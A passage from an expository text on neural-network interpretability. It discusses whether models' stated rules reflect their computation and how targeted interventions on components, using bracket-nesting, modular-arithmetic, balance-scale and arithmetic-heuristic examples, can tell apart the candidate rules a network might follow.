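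Beger and colleagues found that the model's output grid matched the rule it stated in more than 90% of the cases they examined, whether or not the grid was correct. They take this as evidence that the stated rules are reasonable guides to how the models solved the puzzles. The evidence is stronger when an unusual rule predicts an unusual wrong grid, because a generic explanation would be unlikely to match it. When the grid is correct, many rules could have produced it, and the model could have found the rule and the grid separately.

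The models' stated rules were not very stable either. When Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 puzzles, its rule fell into the same category all three times on only about 55% of them. A stated rule is therefore best treated as a candidate to test with new items, especially since the investigator might never have thought of it.

### Changing the computation

A pattern inside a network can help predict which rule the network will follow even if the network doesn't use the pattern to apply that rule. In their study of bracket sequences, Li and colleagues checked whether attention followed the nesting of the brackets on familiar sequences. Networks with this pattern were more likely to apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar sequences, rather than simply count. The pattern predicted the nesting rule even in cases where removing it showed that the network didn't need it to apply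 the rule. The game-playing agents' internal estimates of future reward were similarly misleading about where the agents were heading.

An intervention tests whether a component affects the answers. If disabling it changes nothing, the network may not need it, or another component may have taken over its work. If the answers do change, the investigator still has to find out whether the network has switched rules or just stopped working properly. Suppose a network applies the nesting rule, and someone disables part of it:

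| Result of disabling the component | (()) | ((() | )(() |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network still checks nesting | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| It now only counts brackets | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| It now accepts everything | Accept | Accept | Accept |

If the network switched from nesting to counting, its accuracy on familiar sequences, like those in the two middle columns, would stay at 100%. An investigator who tested only these sequences would wrongly conclude that the component was not involved in nesting. The last column reveals the change but cannot distinguish counting from accepting everything, so the test needs both kinds of item.

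An intervention can create diagnostic items where none existed. Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from each network's representation of the numbers. The Pizza network's accuracy fell to 33%, and to zero for particular values of *a* − *b*, as expected from the Pizza algorithm when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. The Clock network's accuracy did not depend on *a* − *b*. Sorting the sums by *a* − *b* connected the Pizza network's errors to an algorithm, whereas the overall drop alone would have shown only that the network needed more than one circle.

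A more precise intervention changes an internal value instead of removing it, but the altered problem must also be one on which the candidate rules disagree. Suppose a balance-scale network has an internal quantity that seems to represent the distance of the left pile. The problem has 2 weights on peg 3 on the left and 4 on peg 1 on the right, and the network correctly answers "left". Changing the internal distance from 3 to 1 should make it answer "right", but torque, addition and weight-counting all give that answer to the altered problem, so the change would show only that the quantity matters. Changing the distance to 2 is more informative. The torques are then both 4, so a network that uses torque should answer "balance", while one that adds weight and distance should compare 4 with 5 and answer "right".

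Interventions can also put a network into states it may never have reached in training, so its answers may reflect the disruption itself. To control for this, Nikankin and colleagues disabled the neurons for one heuristic at a time, then compared accuracy on 100 problems to which the heuristic applied with accuracy on 100 to which it did not. Similar drops on both sets would point to general damage, while a larger drop on the first set would suggest that the model relied on that heuristic.
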